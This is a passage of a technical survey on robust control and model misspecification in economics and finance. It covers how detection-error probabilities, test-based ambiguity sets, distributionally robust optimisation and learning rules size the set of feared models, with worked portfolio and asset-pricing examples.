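If ā is 1 and σ is 0.5, then x = 0.8y. When the target rises from its normal value of 2 to 2.1, the policymaker should choose 1.68, compared with 2.1 if they ignored the uncertainty. Many macroeconomic models, however, describe only deviations from normal values. Such a model keeps the normal policy at 2 and reduces only the response to the extra 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.08, which gives a policy of 2.08. The reduction for uncertainty is then 0.02, when it should be 0.42.

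Choosing a better p does not help with this. Hansen and Sargent's theory in principle allows alternatives with very strange dynamics, but the decision maker searches for the one that does the most harm by the model's own measure of loss. If that measure counts a slump and a boom of equal size as equally bad, and the model has no lower limit on interest rates, the decision maker will never find a deflationary trap.

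### The edge of the set

Svensson (2000), in *Robust Control Made Simple*, reduced the problem to one equation. Next period's inflation is γπ + αx plus a random shock, where π is current inflation and x is the output gap, which the central bank controls directly. The bank follows the rule x = −fπ and wants to keep a weighted sum of the variances of inflation and the output gap low. It knows only that α and γ lie within certain ranges.

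Under this rule, a fraction γ − αf of today's inflation carries over to the next period. For any f, the worst case is the model in which this fraction is furthest from zero, and in that model γ and α are each at an end of their range. If the bank cares enough about output, the worst case combines the most persistent inflation with the weakest effect of policy.

If the bank weights the two variances equally and is certain that γ is 0.9 and α is 0.3, it chooses f = 0.61. If it knows only that γ lies between 0.8 and 1.0 and α between 0.2 and 0.4, the robust choice is 0.90. Widening the ranges to 0.7–1.1 for γ and 0.1–0.5 for α raises the robust choice to 2.26, although the bank's best estimate of the economy has not changed.

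Svensson pointed out that economists had promoted robust control as needing fewer prior assumptions than the Bayesian approach. If the worst case is always at the edge of the set of models, the assumption about where that edge lies decides the outcome. A Bayesian might also find the models there extremely improbable, and the bank would then be basing its policy on models it hardly believes. He added that the bank commits to a rule forever, when it could first watch the economy and learn.

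Later work on monetary policy supports the point about assumptions. Rustem, Wieland and Zakovic (2005), in *Stochastic Optimization and Worst-Case Analysis in Monetary Policy Design*, found that worst-case rules for the euro area were not extremely activist, but these rules guard against parameter ranges that the policymaker must choose. Barlevy (2009), in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, showed that robust control leads to gradual policy in a variant of Brainard's model and aggressive policy in some others. So even whether policy should be gradual or aggressive depends on which uncertainties the modeller includes.

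Calibration gives the edge of the model set a justification that Svensson's ranges lack. The edge moves inward as data accumulate, and the models on it cannot conflict badly with the data. Even at p = 0.10, the odds against the worst case are 27 to 1, which does not make it "exceedingly" improbable on statistical grounds. However, the worst case is still at the edge, so the advice still depends on where the edge is, and that now depends on p.

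### The level of p

Hansen and colleagues left the choice of detection-error probability open in 2002. Giordani and Söderlind used 0.20, as did Dennis and colleagues. Djeutem and Kasa accepted values from 0.10 to 0.20, and Barillas and colleagues needed about 0.03 to explain the whole equity premium. Bonhomme and Weidner mention 0.01 and 0.05 in *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018). For the investor with fifty years of data, lowering p from 0.20 to 0.05 reduces the portion of their wealth held in shares from about half to zero.

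Researchers usually justify a particular level by its resemblance to the conventions of significance testing. Bonhomme and Weidner also quote the statisticians Peter Huber and Elvezio Ronchetti, who argue that robust methods should protect against deviations too small for standard tests to find, because modellers can detect and correct larger ones. This is a good reason to shrink the set of models as the data record grows, but it gives no reason to choose 5% over 20%.

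Statistics alone cannot determine the right threshold for p, because p does not measure the consequences of being wrong. A decision maker should be willing to guard against models that are fairly easy to detect only if the precautions cause small losses. The two robust policies that Dennis and colleagues compared had the same p but very different losses, and it is hard to see why the same threshold should apply to both. But if each decision maker may adjust p according to the losses from caution, critics can again say that p is a free parameter.

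The equal prior weights are also questionable, because an economist usually has some reason for choosing the reference model. Suppose they give it a prior probability of 90%, so that they switch to the worst case only when the data favour it by more than 9 to 1. For two models with p = 0.10, they would then wrongly switch less than 2% of the time when the reference model was true, but fail to recognise the worst case about a third of the time when it was true. Their confidence in the reference model makes the worst case harder to detect, so a limit based only on detection would allow more caution, even though the same confidence makes the worst case less reasonable to fear.

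### Opposite fears from the same record

Two people with the same data and the same p can plan for opposite worst cases. With fifty years of the share returns used earlier and p = 0.10, someone who owns shares plans for a premium of 0.6 percentage points a year instead of 6.4. Someone who has sold shares short, and so loses when they rise, plans for a premium of 12.2 points.

A Bayesian finds this strange, because what a person owns is not evidence about future returns. The reply, which seems right, is that neither investor believes their worst case. They accept the same reference model and consider the same set of alternatives, but different alternatives would hurt each of them. One would expect the same of any precaution. For example, a farmer and a hotel owner with the same weather forecast may prepare for different kinds of bad weather.

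The standard calibration, however, makes the size of the set of models depend on the decision maker's goals, because it chooses θ by testing the worst case from one decision problem. Balter and Pelsser (2015), in *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing*, object that this produces only one acceptable worst case, for one problem. If the decision maker's objective changes, θ has to be calculated again, and the new value may admit models that the old one excluded. Balter and Pelsser also criticise Hansen and Sargent for motivating their approach with a limit on entropy but then using a fixed penalty instead.

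### Hard to detect, but implausible or ruinous

Rare disasters show most clearly that how hard an alternative model is to detect can differ from how reasonable it is to fear. Suppose the reference model gives a market crash a probability of 0.01% a year and an alternative gives it 1%. After fifty years, the test amounts to checking whether a crash has happened. Under the alternative, there is a 61% chance that none has and that the statistician wrongly picks the reference model. Under the reference model, the error rate is 0.5%. The average of the two error rates is p = 0.30, higher than any level in use. Even a crash probability of 3.2% a year, more than 300 times the reference value, has a p of 0.10.

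The size of the crash does not affect this calculation, so a crash that destroys 90% of an investor's wealth is as hard to detect as an equally likely one that destroys 10%. A set defined by detectability alone would therefore allow a 90% loss every 31 years on average. Other countries' experience, or an understanding of how the market works, may make this very implausible, but the test uses only the one record.

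The same example shows why a decision maker might be right to worry anyway. Fifty years without a crash favour the reference model over the 1% alternative by only 1.6 to 1. A single crash would be decisive evidence for the alternative, but the investor would already have lost the money. Sims's deflationary spiral is a similar risk, since the central bank would get its clearest evidence by falling into one.

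A low detection-error probability is not always reassuring. It means that a long record would have revealed the error if the error had been there all along. If the economy changes next year, no amount of past data will show the change. A decision maker who worries about such breaks needs a test on future data.

### A test on future data

Balter and Pelsser imagine a statistician testing models after a further T years. The decision maker fixes the ambiguity set in advance, independently of any decision, to include the models that the statistician would still have trouble rejecting.

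1. Choose α, the acceptable chance of rejecting the reference model when it is true. The conventional value is 5%.
2. Choose the power that makes a test useful, meaning the chance of rejecting the reference model when the alternative is true. They use 80%.
3. Choose the horizon T, the period over which no further structural break is likely.
4. Put every alternative into the set for which the best possible test has a power of at most 80%.

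For a constant mean shift the radius follows in a few lines. Add up the T future shocks and divide by √T. The result is standard normal under the reference model, so a test with α = 5% rejects when it exceeds 1.645. Under an alternative with shift w, the same quantity has mean w√T. The power is therefore Φ(w√T − 1.645), which reaches 80% when w√T is 1.645 + 0.842. Hence the largest permitted shift is

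k = 2.49/√T.

(Balter and Pelsser report 2.48 because they round each term first.) This is nearly the same as choosing p = 0.107 for a record of length T, so the new construction hardly changes the amount of caution. But the decision maker now has to justify a horizon and two error rates, and can do so before knowing which decision the set will be used for.

In real alternatives, the shift may vary over time. Balter and Pelsser allow it to depend on everything that has happened so far, as long as it never exceeds k. This makes the set "rectangular", which means roughly that the limit applies separately at each moment, so a decision maker never wants to abandon today's plan later merely because time has passed. They then prove that every model in the set passes the test. The power can be written as the expected value of a convex function of the likelihood ratio, which always averages one under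 the reference model. Making the ratio more volatile raises this expected value, and the ratio is most volatile when the shift is as large as possible at all times. A constant shift of size k is therefore the easiest model in the set to detect, and k was chosen so that its power is exactly 80%.

Rectangularity applies the limit at each moment, so it rules out large, short breaks, which are among the errors that a test has most trouble finding. For example, if T is fifty years, k is 0.35. The set then excludes a shift of one standard deviation that lasts a single year, because one is greater than 0.35, even though a test would detect that shift only 26% of the time.

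Balter and Pelsser applied the set to Merton's portfolio problem. With a risk aversion of 3, a premium of 6% and volatility of 16%, an investor without doubts holds 78% in shares, while the robust investor holds 26.5% with a horizon of 100 years and 41.6% with a horizon of 200. If risk aversion is 1 and the premium is 4%, the holding falls from 156% to 1.25% at 100 years and to 46.7% at 200. Reproducing the two 100-year results with Maenhout's penalty would require adding 5.86 to the first investor's risk aversion and 124 to the second's, even though their doubt is the same, so the penalty cannot measure doubt.

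In slides for a 2018 talk with the same title, Balter and Pelsser (2018) applied the method to two of Maenhout's calibrations. The calibration to returns from 1891 to 1994 implies a shift of 0.225 standard deviations a year, which would take 122 years of data to detect with 80% power. The calibration to returns from 1947 to 1996 implies a shift of 0.495, which would take only 25 years to detect with the same power, and a century of data would raise the power to 99.95%. By the formula for constant shifts, the detection-error probabilities over the actual records are about 0.13 and 0.04, respectively, so the post-war investor looks much too pessimistic by both measures.

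The horizon T is the weak point of this limit. A longer horizon shrinks the set of alternative models, because the imagined statistician has more data to tell them apart. But an investor who plans further ahead would normally be less sure that the model will hold, and Balter and Pelsser concede that such an investor might want to adjust T for this reason. If the data contain no structural break, nobody can use them to estimate when the next one will occur.

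### A neighbourhood for estimates

Bonhomme and Weidner study estimation when a researcher's reference model may be wrong. The researcher wants an estimate with the smallest possible worst-case mean squared error. Bonhomme and Weidner use the detection-error probability p to fix one neighbourhood around the model, so that the researcher can compare different estimators on equal terms. They contrast this with Hansen and Sargent's worst cases, which are specific to a decision.

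The neighbourhood contains every model within a chosen distance of the reference model. Bonhomme and Weidner increase the distance until the model in it that is easiest to detect has a detection-error probability of p. If the only doubt concerns the mean of a normal variable, the limit is the same as in the earlier formula for a constant shift. With several parameters, the limit depends on how the researcher weighs an error in one against an error in another. If one parameter is much easier to estimate than the rest, it determines the size of the whole neighbourhood, which may then exclude much larger errors in the others even though no test would find them. Bonhomme and Weidner suggest weighting each parameter by how precisely it can be estimated from the data.

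Doubt about a model affects an estimate differently from a portfolio choice. Suppose theory predicts that shares earn 0.4 standard deviations a year above the safe rate, but the average over fifty years is 0.3. A researcher who trusts the theory completely reports 0.4. Bonhomme and Weidner's formula puts 74% of the weight on the data at p = 0.20 and 92% at p = 0.05, which gives an estimate of 0.31. More doubt moves the estimate towards the data, so it would raise the estimate if the average were higher than the theory predicted. The researcher has no reason to prefer a low estimate, because an estimate can be wrong in either direction.

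Their regression example exposes a problem with any limit based on detection. A researcher wants to know how one variable, say schooling, affects another, say wages, but an unobserved factor such as ability may influence both. The reference model says there is no such factor. Checking this requires an instrument, a variable that affects schooling but has no other connection with wages. If the instrument barely affects schooling, the data can hardly reveal the hidden factor. As that effect approaches zero, the neighbourhood size given by the formula grows without limit. Bonhomme and Weidner accept this and recommend a large neighbourhood. But a weak instrument is no reason to think that ability could account for arbitrarily large differences in wages. The researcher needs a limit based on what they know about ability, which p cannot provide.

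Their main application is a Mexican programme that paid families to keep children in school. A model fitted only to villages without the programme can't show whether taking part carries a stigma, because nobody there takes part. If the model is wrong about stigma, more data from those villages would not make the error any easier to detect.

### Sets sized by the observed data

Researchers in operations research and machine learning use worst-case sets in what they call distributionally robust optimisation. Their reference model often puts equal probability on each past observation. They commonly make the set large enough to contain the true distribution with 90%, 95% or 99% probability.

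This coverage requirement differs from difficulty of detection. For a single mean, a one-sided 95% interval extends 1.64 standard errors below the estimate. Balter and Pelsser observe that this corresponds to a test with a power of only 50%, so their own set, which extends 2.49 standard errors, is larger. With ten unknown means, the coverage region is larger. It extends 4.28 standard errors in the worst direction to cover all ten with 95% probability, while Balter and Pelsser's limit stays at 2.49. The coverage region has to allow for errors in every direction at once, whereas their statistician tests against one known alternative.

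Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, call the coverage approach "open loop", because the user picks a confidence level without regard to the data or the objective. They propose judging robustness by how decisions perform on new data. Their starting point is an approximation for small amounts of robustness. With relative entropy as the penalty, the robust value of a decision is close to

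mean reward − (variance of reward)/(2θ),

so a robust decision maker gives up some average reward to make the reward less variable. At first the exchange is very favourable. The ordinary decision maker has already maximised the mean, and near a maximum a small change in the decision hardly affects it. The loss in the mean therefore grows with the square of the change, while the variance falls in direct proportion to it.

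Gotoh and colleagues estimated both effects with the bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the observed data. In their first test, a model classified breast tumours from 569 cases. A little robustness improved the average score on new samples by 1.1% and cut its variance by 33%. Doubling the robustness brought the average back to its original level and cut the variance by almost 40%. In their second test, an investor chose among ten assets using only 50 months of returns. Every degree of robustness lowered the investor's average utility, but one setting cut the variance by 42% while lowering average utility by 0.07%. The usual confidence levels led to very conservative portfolios.

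Someone who chose the amount of robustness only to maximize the average would have chosen none in the second test. Gotoh and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the mean against the variance for many values of θ and having the user pick a point on the curve. The curve shows how much average performance each degree of caution gives up, which p does not show. The bootstrap only resamples past data, so it shows how sensitive a decision is to the particular sample but can't reveal the risk of a crash or structural break that the sample does not contain.

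Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, address changes that occur after a system goes into use. They assume that a fraction ε of future cases may come from any distribution whatever. If losses have no upper limit, the worst case is then infinite for every decision. Their solution is to learn from the data a region that holds most of the probability, and to confine the arbitrary cases to it. The worst-case loss is

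(1 − ε) × average loss + ε × largest loss in the region,

with both terms taken inside the region. A separate condition bounds the losses outside it.

To find the region, they split the data in two. One part determines its shape, such as an ellipse around the centre, and the other determines its size. With m observations in the second part, they can estimate the region's probability to within √(ln 40/(2m)) with 95% confidence. This margin is 0.04 for 1,000 observations but 0.27 for 25, so they can't confirm from a small sample that a region holds much more than 70% of the probability. In tests on stock control, house prices and the classification of online comments, Chen and colleagues report better results on new data than with standard robust methods. The data do not determine ε, however, and without a sample from the new environment, the user has to choose it by validation on the existing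 data.

### Advice from the same fifty years

The investor's problem allows a direct comparison of the methods. The investor has a risk aversion of 2 and a sample of fifty annual returns, with an average premium of 0.4 standard deviations a year. The investor uses each method to decide how far to lower that premium before applying Merton's formula.

| Method | Setting | Reduction in premium, standard deviations | Share of wealth in shares |
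|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt | – | 0 | 125% |
| Detection error | p = 0.20 | 0.24 | 51% |
| Detection error | p = 0.10 | 0.36 | 12% |
| Balter and Pelsser | 50-year horizon | 0.35 | 15% |
| Balter and Pelsser | 100-year horizon | 0.25 | 47% |
| Coverage | two-sided 95% interval | 0.28 | 38% |
| Chen and colleagues | ε = 5% | about 0.11 | about 90% |
| Bonhomme and Weidner | estimate at p = 0.05 | 0 | 125% |

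The figure for Chen and colleagues assumes that the investor uses half the sample to set the size of the region, which then typically extends 2.2 standard deviations from the centre. Bonhomme and Weidner's estimate does not change the premium because the theory and the sample agree here. An investor who instead treated their neighbourhood at p = 0.05 as an ambiguity set and applied the maxmin rule would hold no shares.

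A curve like the one Gotoh and colleagues recommend shows that the stricter settings give up a lot of gain for little further reduction in variance. Reducing the holding from 125% to 112% lowers the investor's risk-adjusted gain by 1% and the variance of their return by 19%. Halving the original holding lowers the gain by 25% and the variance by 75%. Reducing it to 12%, as p = 0.10 requires, lowers the gain by 82% and the variance by 99%. An investor who fears only that the sample was lucky would probably stop well before that point. Expecting the next fifty years to differ from the last fifty is a better reason to go further, but that reason does not depend on how hard it is to detect errors in the old data.

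## Adding learning to the fear of misspecification, 2003–2026

A detection-error probability describes a statistician who examines one record and makes one decision, but real decision makers keep receiving data. An investor who fears that the premium on shares is 0.6 percentage points instead of 6.4 will know more in ten years, and their fear would probably change. Anderson and colleagues left this learning out in 2003, arguing that ruling out the relevant alternatives takes so long that someone who discounts the future accepts misspecification as permanent.

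### How permanent is an error that is hard to detect?

The argument depends on whether evidence accumulates more slowly than the future loses importance. Suppose someone thinks today that the reference model and a worst case with a constant mean shift w are equally likely. After t more quarters they would pick the wrong model with probability Φ(−|w|√t/2). Weighting each future quarter by a discount rate of δ and averaging gives

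average error = ½[1 − |w|/√(w² + 8δ)].

Someone who never learned would stay at 0.5.

| Mean shift w, per quarter | Error rate after 50 more years | Average error, discounting at 2% a year | Average error, discounting at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| 0.40 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The consumers in the earlier sections discount the future at 2% a year or less. At a shift of 0.18, the shift that p = 0.10 permits after fifty years of quarterly data, learning would remove about two-thirds of their mistakes, so the argument is weak for them. It is stronger for a shift of 0.05, or for someone who discounts at 10% a year.

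Most applications also assume that the reference model generates the data, so the decision maker's doubts are, as Anderson and colleagues put it, "just in his head". If a consumer who fears a shift of 0.18 keeps observing the data, the evidence should increasingly favour the reference model, with typical odds of about 27 to 1 after another fifty years. But θ stays fixed, so the consumer remains as afraid as before.

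A better defence is that errors may change. If a shift of 0.18 lasts ten years before a different error replaces it, a statistician has only forty quarters to notice it and will misjudge it 28% of the time, however long the whole record is. Misspecification is permanent in this case because old evidence stops being relevant, not because of impatience. Anyone who relies on this defence has to say which features of the economy change and which stay fixed long enough to learn.

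### Doubts about dynamics and doubts about hidden states

In *Recursive robust estimation and control without commitment*, a 2005 discussion paper that became a journal article in 2007, Hansen and Sargent let the decision maker learn without trusting what they learn. Some part of the world is hidden, such as an unknown parameter, a slowly moving component of income, or which of several models is right. The decision maker observes signals and applies Bayes' rule under the reference model to find the probability q(z) of each possible hidden state z.

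They can then doubt two things. The reference model may be wrong about what happens next, even for someone who knows the hidden state. The probabilities q(z) may also be wrong. Each doubt has its own penalty parameter. For a future utility V, the decision maker first calculates, for every possible z,

V₁(z) = −θ₁ log E[exp(−V/θ₁) | z],

and then combines the results across hidden states:

V₂ = −θ₂ log Σ q(z) exp(−V₁(z)/θ₂).

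Both steps use the exponential tilting from the penalty form of robust control. A low θ₁ represents distrust of the dynamics, and a low θ₂ represents distrust of the probabilities. Setting either parameter to infinity removes the corresponding distrust.

Ellsberg's urns show why two parameters are useful. Suppose that urn A contains 50 black balls and urn B contains either 30 or 70, with equal probability. A winning bet pays $100. Someone neutral towards ordinary risk has θ₁ = ∞, because they trust the draw from an urn of known composition. With θ₂ = 20, they value a bet on urn A at $50 and a bet on urn B at $41, which matches the pattern Ellsberg described. With θ₁ = θ₂ = 20, they value both bets at about $14 and are indifferent between the urns.

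This result holds whenever the two parameters are equal and utility does not depend directly on the hidden state, because the two steps then merge into one. Only the average probabilities of the signals matter, so the decision maker does not care whether the uncertainty comes from the draw or from the composition of the urn. A single θ can therefore make someone cautious, but not more cautious about unknown odds than about known ones.

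Hansen and Sargent's decision maker distrusts the reference model but still uses the q(z) that Bayes' rule gives under it. This saves a great deal of work, because they solve one estimation problem instead of a separate one for every alternative. It also introduces some inconsistency, because the worst-case beliefs about a hidden state that they plan today to hold next quarter may differ from the ones they adopt when next quarter comes. This happens because the most damaging error when looking ahead to future losses to choose an action can differ from the most damaging error when looking back at past signals to estimate a hidden state.

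The inconsistency concerns only the hidden states. One can still construct consistent worst-case probabilities for the signals, and these are enough for decisions and asset prices as long as utility does not depend directly on anything hidden. A detection test should also use these probabilities, since the signals are the only data available. *Robust hidden Markov LQG problems* (Hansen, Mayer and Sargent, 2010) showed how to calibrate the parameters this way in four versions of the problem, one of which removes the inconsistency.

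If the decision maker must choose one worst-case model at the start, and discounts utility but not relative entropy, the effective penalty at date t is θ/β^t. With a quarterly discount factor β of 0.995, the penalty doubles every 35 years. A loss a century away counts for little today, but distorting the model's probabilities at that date adds as much relative entropy as distorting them now. Fear of the distant future therefore fades, whatever the data show. Hansen and Sargent's recursive version also discounts entropy, which prevents this fading. How long fear lasts thus depends partly on whether entropy is discounted, as well as on how slowly people learn.

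### Two models of growth that fit equally well

In 2002 Hansen and colleagues found that hidden components of income added little to the price of doubt once they held the detection-error probability p fixed. Hansen and Sargent (2010) used the new method in *Fragile beliefs and the price of uncertainty* to study how that price changes over time. Their consumer considers two models of American consumption growth. In both, quarterly growth is the sum of a long-run average, a hidden component, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.468%. The models differ mainly in how fast the hidden component fades.

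| | Persistent model | Less persistent model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the hidden component that survives each quarter | 0.99 | 0.499 |
| Standard deviation of its shocks | 0.075% | 0.231% |
| Average growth per quarter | 0.54% | 0.468% |
| Eventual effect of a one-standard-deviation shock on the level of consumption | 7.5% | 0.46% |

Hansen and Sargent chose the parameters of the less persistent model so that both models have virtually the same likelihood for the 247 quarters from 1948 to 2009. A consumer who starts with a probability of 0.5 for each model therefore ends with 0.5, although the probabilities move in between. After 62 years of data, the consumer is no more certain which model is right, even though the answer affects their future consumption by several percentage points. The example supports the claim that doubts can last, but Hansen and Sargent constructed it to do so.

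An ordinary Bayesian would average the two models and price assets with the average. Hansen and Sargent's consumer tilts the probabilities first. Let π be the Bayesian probability of the persistent model, and let U₁ and U₀ be the consumer's lifetime value under the persistent and less persistent models. The worst-case probability π̃ satisfies

π̃/(1 − π̃) = [π/(1 − π)] × exp[(U₀ − U₁)/θ₂],

so the consumer leans towards whichever model promises the worse life. This is usually the persistent one, where bad shocks last for decades and the hidden component is harder to estimate.

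The values U₁ and U₀ each contain a part that depends on current growth forecasts and a part that doesn't. The second part is lower in the persistent model, by 7.46 at the start of the sample and 7.25 at the end. With 1/θ₂ = 0.64, this difference alone multiplies the odds of the persistent model by more than 100, which would turn a probability of 0.5 into 0.99. After several good quarters, the persistent model predicts continued high growth, so the values move closer together, the tilt toward that model weakens, and the consumer treats the good news as temporary. After bad quarters, the values move apart, the tilt grows, and the consumer treats the bad news as lasting.

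In 2004, Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron explained several asset-pricing puzzles by assuming that investors are certain growth has a persistent component, although consumption data can't confirm it. Fragile beliefs partly justify this assumption. If θ₂ is low enough, π̃ is close to one, and a consumer who knows that the data are inconclusive behaves in many respects like Bansal and Yaron's investor.

### Doubt that moves prices

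Doubt affects the price of exposure to consumption shocks in three ways. Distrust of the dynamics adds 0.468% divided by θ₁, which is about 0.03 a quarter and constant. Distrust of the estimated hidden components adds an amount that changes as the estimates become more precise and as the tilt moves between models. Distrust of the model probabilities adds

(π − π̃)(m₁ − m₀)/0.468%,

where m₁ and m₀ are the growth forecasts of the persistent and less persistent models. This last part can have either sign.

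Suppose π is 0.5 and π̃ is 0.95. In a slump, the persistent model might forecast growth 0.1 percentage points a quarter lower than its rival. The formula then adds 0.10 to the price of risk, a large amount when the observed price is about 0.25. The consumer dreads another bad quarter making the persistent model more probable, so they pay less for assets that lose value in bad quarters. In a boom, the persistent model might forecast growth 0.1 points higher, and the formula then subtracts 0.10. Another good quarter would also make the persistent model more probable, so the consumer partly fears good news.

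The earlier calibrations produced constant or nearly constant prices of doubt. In this one, the prices tend to be high in bad times and low in good times, as economists believe they are in actual markets, even though the consumer's preferences and the volatility of consumption don't change.

Hansen and Sargent calibrated the two parameters in turn. They set θ₁ to give a detection-error probability of 0.4 for errors in the dynamics, treating the hidden components as visible. They then set θ₂ so that the overall probability, using only the signals, was 0.2. The 0.4 appears to be a mistake. That probability matches a shift of 0.033 standard deviations in the noise alone. In the persistent model, the worst case also shifts the shocks to the hidden component, because these do far more damage. With a discount rate of about 0.2% a quarter, which other figures in the paper imply, their formula gives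 a total shift of about 0.44. A statistician who could see the hidden component would miss this shift in fewer than one in a thousand records. The corresponding shift in the less persistent model is 0.046, which gives a detection-error probability of 0.36. The average for the two models is 0.18.

The mistake matters because that implausible shift accounts for more than nine-tenths of the gap of 7.46. The consumer therefore leans towards the persistent model partly out of fear of an error within it that would be easy to detect if the model's hidden component were visible.

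Another calibration in the same paper avoids the problem. It sets θ₁ to infinity, so that the consumer trusts the dynamics, and 1/θ₂ to 1.72, which again gives an overall p of 0.2. The consumer still leans towards the persistent model, but doubt now always raises the price of risk, and the consumer is much less inclined to fear good news. In a third version the consumer can see the hidden components, 1/θ₁ is 1.97 and overall p is still 0.2, and the price varies much less. (The shifts of 0.046 and 0.445 that the paper prints for this version belong to 1/θ₁ = 7. At 1.97 they would be 0.013 and 0.125, which do average to the stated p of 0.3.)

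Anderson and colleagues had found that when the consumer has one kind of doubt, p almost determines the price of doubt, whatever the details of the model. With two kinds, many pairs of θ₁ and θ₂ give the same p, but their prices can behave quite differently over time. An economist who reports p = 0.2 therefore still has to say what the consumer is unsure about.

### How the length of a period changes fear

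A penalty parameter θ₂ that produces a sensible amount of doubt with quarterly decisions produces far too little with daily ones. Suppose a consumer's uncertainty about annual growth has a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 1%. If θ₂ is 0.01 and one decision covers the whole year, doubt lowers the value of that year's growth by 0.5 percentage points. If the consumer instead makes four quarterly decisions and learns nothing in between, the total reduction over the year is 0.125 points. With 252 daily decisions, it is 0.002 points.

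Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, explain why. Over a period of length ε, an unknown growth rate μ changes utility by εμ, so being wrong about μ matters less as the period shrinks. But the relative entropy of a distorted belief about μ does not depend on ε. In each period, the consumer would incur the full entropy penalty for a pessimistic belief to guard against a tiny loss, so as the period shrinks they stop guarding against it. By contrast, ordinary risk and the compensation for it both shrink in proportion to ε.

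They therefore multiply the penalty by ε. In the example the reduction is then 0.5 points however often the consumer decides, and in continuous time the consumer values uncertain growth at

−κ log E[exp(−μ/κ)],

where κ is the penalty per unit of time.

Hansen and Sargent (2011), in *Robustness and ambiguity in continuous time*, had already used detection theory to decide how to adjust the entropy of hidden states as the period shrinks. Detection theory suits this purpose because a wrong belief about average growth is no easier to discover when the consumer acts daily instead of yearly. A penalty that makes the consumer 250 times less pessimistic for acting daily therefore can't be a measure of plausibility.

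Even the rescaled penalty does not keep p constant over time. Suppose the consumer's belief about growth is normal and becomes more precise with each year of data. The worst-case belief lies below the estimate by the variance of that belief divided by κ, so quadrupling the years of data cuts the distance to a quarter. To keep p constant, the distance would have to fall only by half. If the worst case has p = 0.10 after fifty years, it has p = 0.26 after two hundred. A learner with a fixed penalty therefore becomes confident faster than detection-error calibration implies. The 2003 decision maker never becomes more confident, because the shift is fixed.

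### Keeping only the models that pass a test

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a different way to learn in *Learning under Ambiguity* (2007). Their decision maker begins with a set of theories and, after each observation, compares how well each has predicted the data so far. The decision maker keeps only theories whose likelihood is at least a fraction α of the best theory's, updates the remaining theories by Bayes' rule, and applies the maxmin rule to them. A rejected theory can return if later data raise its relative likelihood enough.

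With a constant mean and normal shocks, the decision maker keeps every mean that lies within √(2 ln(1/α)/T) standard deviations of the sample average. With α = 1/27 and fifty years of returns, that limit is 0.36 standard deviations. A detection-error probability of 0.10 permits the same shift from the reference model's mean, so the two methods allow the same range of means if the sample average equals the reference model's mean.

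The two methods give different answers when the data are surprising. Suppose an investor expects, from theory, a premium of 0.4 standard deviations a year. With a limit fixed in advance at p = 0.10, they hold 12% of their wealth in shares whatever returns actually were. If the premium averaged 0.2 over the fifty years, Epstein and Schneider's investor includes negative premiums in the set and holds no shares. If it averaged 0.6, the lowest premium in the set is 0.24, and they hold 74%. An economist using detection-error probabilities would probably re-estimate the reference model in both cases, but the calibration includes no rule for when to do this.

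Market crashes show the difference more clearly. Suppose again that the reference model gives a crash a probability of 0.01% a year. After fifty years without a crash, a likelihood test at α = 1/27 keeps every annual probability up to 6.4%, so it allows more fear than p = 0.10, which permits up to 3.2%. After fifty years with one crash, the best-fitting probability is 2%, and the reference model's likelihood is about one seventy-fifth as high. Epstein and Schneider's decision maker would then drop the reference model. The standard calibration would keep it at the centre of the set, because p is calculated from the records that could occur, not the one observed.

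Epstein and Schneider's decision maker may remain uncertain even after learning, because they allow several likelihoods for each theory to represent features of the world that the decision maker expects never to understand. An investor might believe that a fixed parameter determines the average premium, but that poorly understood forces move each year's premium by up to 0.1 standard deviations either way. More data narrow the range for the fixed parameter but do not reduce the 0.1, so the permanent part of misspecification is where the investor has a reason to expect it.

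The fraction α is as arbitrary as p. A cutoff of 1/7 in place of 1/27 would reduce the range from 0.36 to 0.28, and with a sample average of 0.4 it would raise the holding of shares from 12% to 38%. (Infra-Bayesian updating, which comes from a different literature, has no such cutoff.)

### Named models and vaguer departures

The choice of what can be learned also shaped Hansen and Sargent's later work. Hansen and Sargent (2016) began to include specific parametric models in the set of alternatives, along with unspecified ones. In *Structured Uncertainty and Model Misspecification* (2019), they called the parametric models "structured" and the rest "unstructured". A structured model, such as one in which a given share of any slump carries over to the next quarter, has a definite form and a motivation. Its parameters may vary over time in ways that the decision maker can't describe with probabilities.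 Unstructured models are statistically close to a structured one but have no particular form.

In *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent (2022) treat the choice among structured models as ambiguity and the flaws in each model as misspecification. They limit the set of structured models and penalize departures from each one using relative entropy.

A single entropy limit for everything makes the set of models far too big if plans must stay consistent over time. A limit on total entropy over a long record allows a large error in any one quarter, provided the other quarters contain little. Consistency requires the set to also include combinations of its models, one of which has a large error in every quarter. Limiting the parameters of the structured models in each quarter avoids this problem, as does a penalty.

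The investor from earlier sections illustrates how the layers combine. Suppose the premium on shares in the structured models ranges from 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations a year, around the reference value of 0.4, and Maenhout's penalty, with 1/θ = 3, covers departures from each model. The last column uses fifty years of data.

| Doubts included | Share of wealth in shares | Worst-case shift | Detection-error probability |
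|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Structured models only | 94% | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Departures from the reference model only | 50% | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Both | 37.5% | 0.28 | 0.16 |

When the investor has both doubts, the departure from the worst structured model accounts for 0.18 of the shift and would by itself have p = 0.26. Each layer looks hard to detect alone, but the combined worst case the investor plans for is easier to detect than either. An economist who sets the size of each layer separately to give an acceptable p can therefore end up with a p that is too low for the two together.

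Hansen and Sargent use relative entropy to set the size of the layers, and check them with Chernoff's measure of how fast errors in telling models apart disappear. Substantive knowledge can help with the structured layer. For example, an economist may have evidence from other countries about how long slumps last, and can use it to exclude models that data from the country being studied don't rule out. Sims's complaint that robust control concentrates on minor uncertainties is also somewhat weaker here, since a modeller can include the major ones in the set, though the modeller may not think of them.

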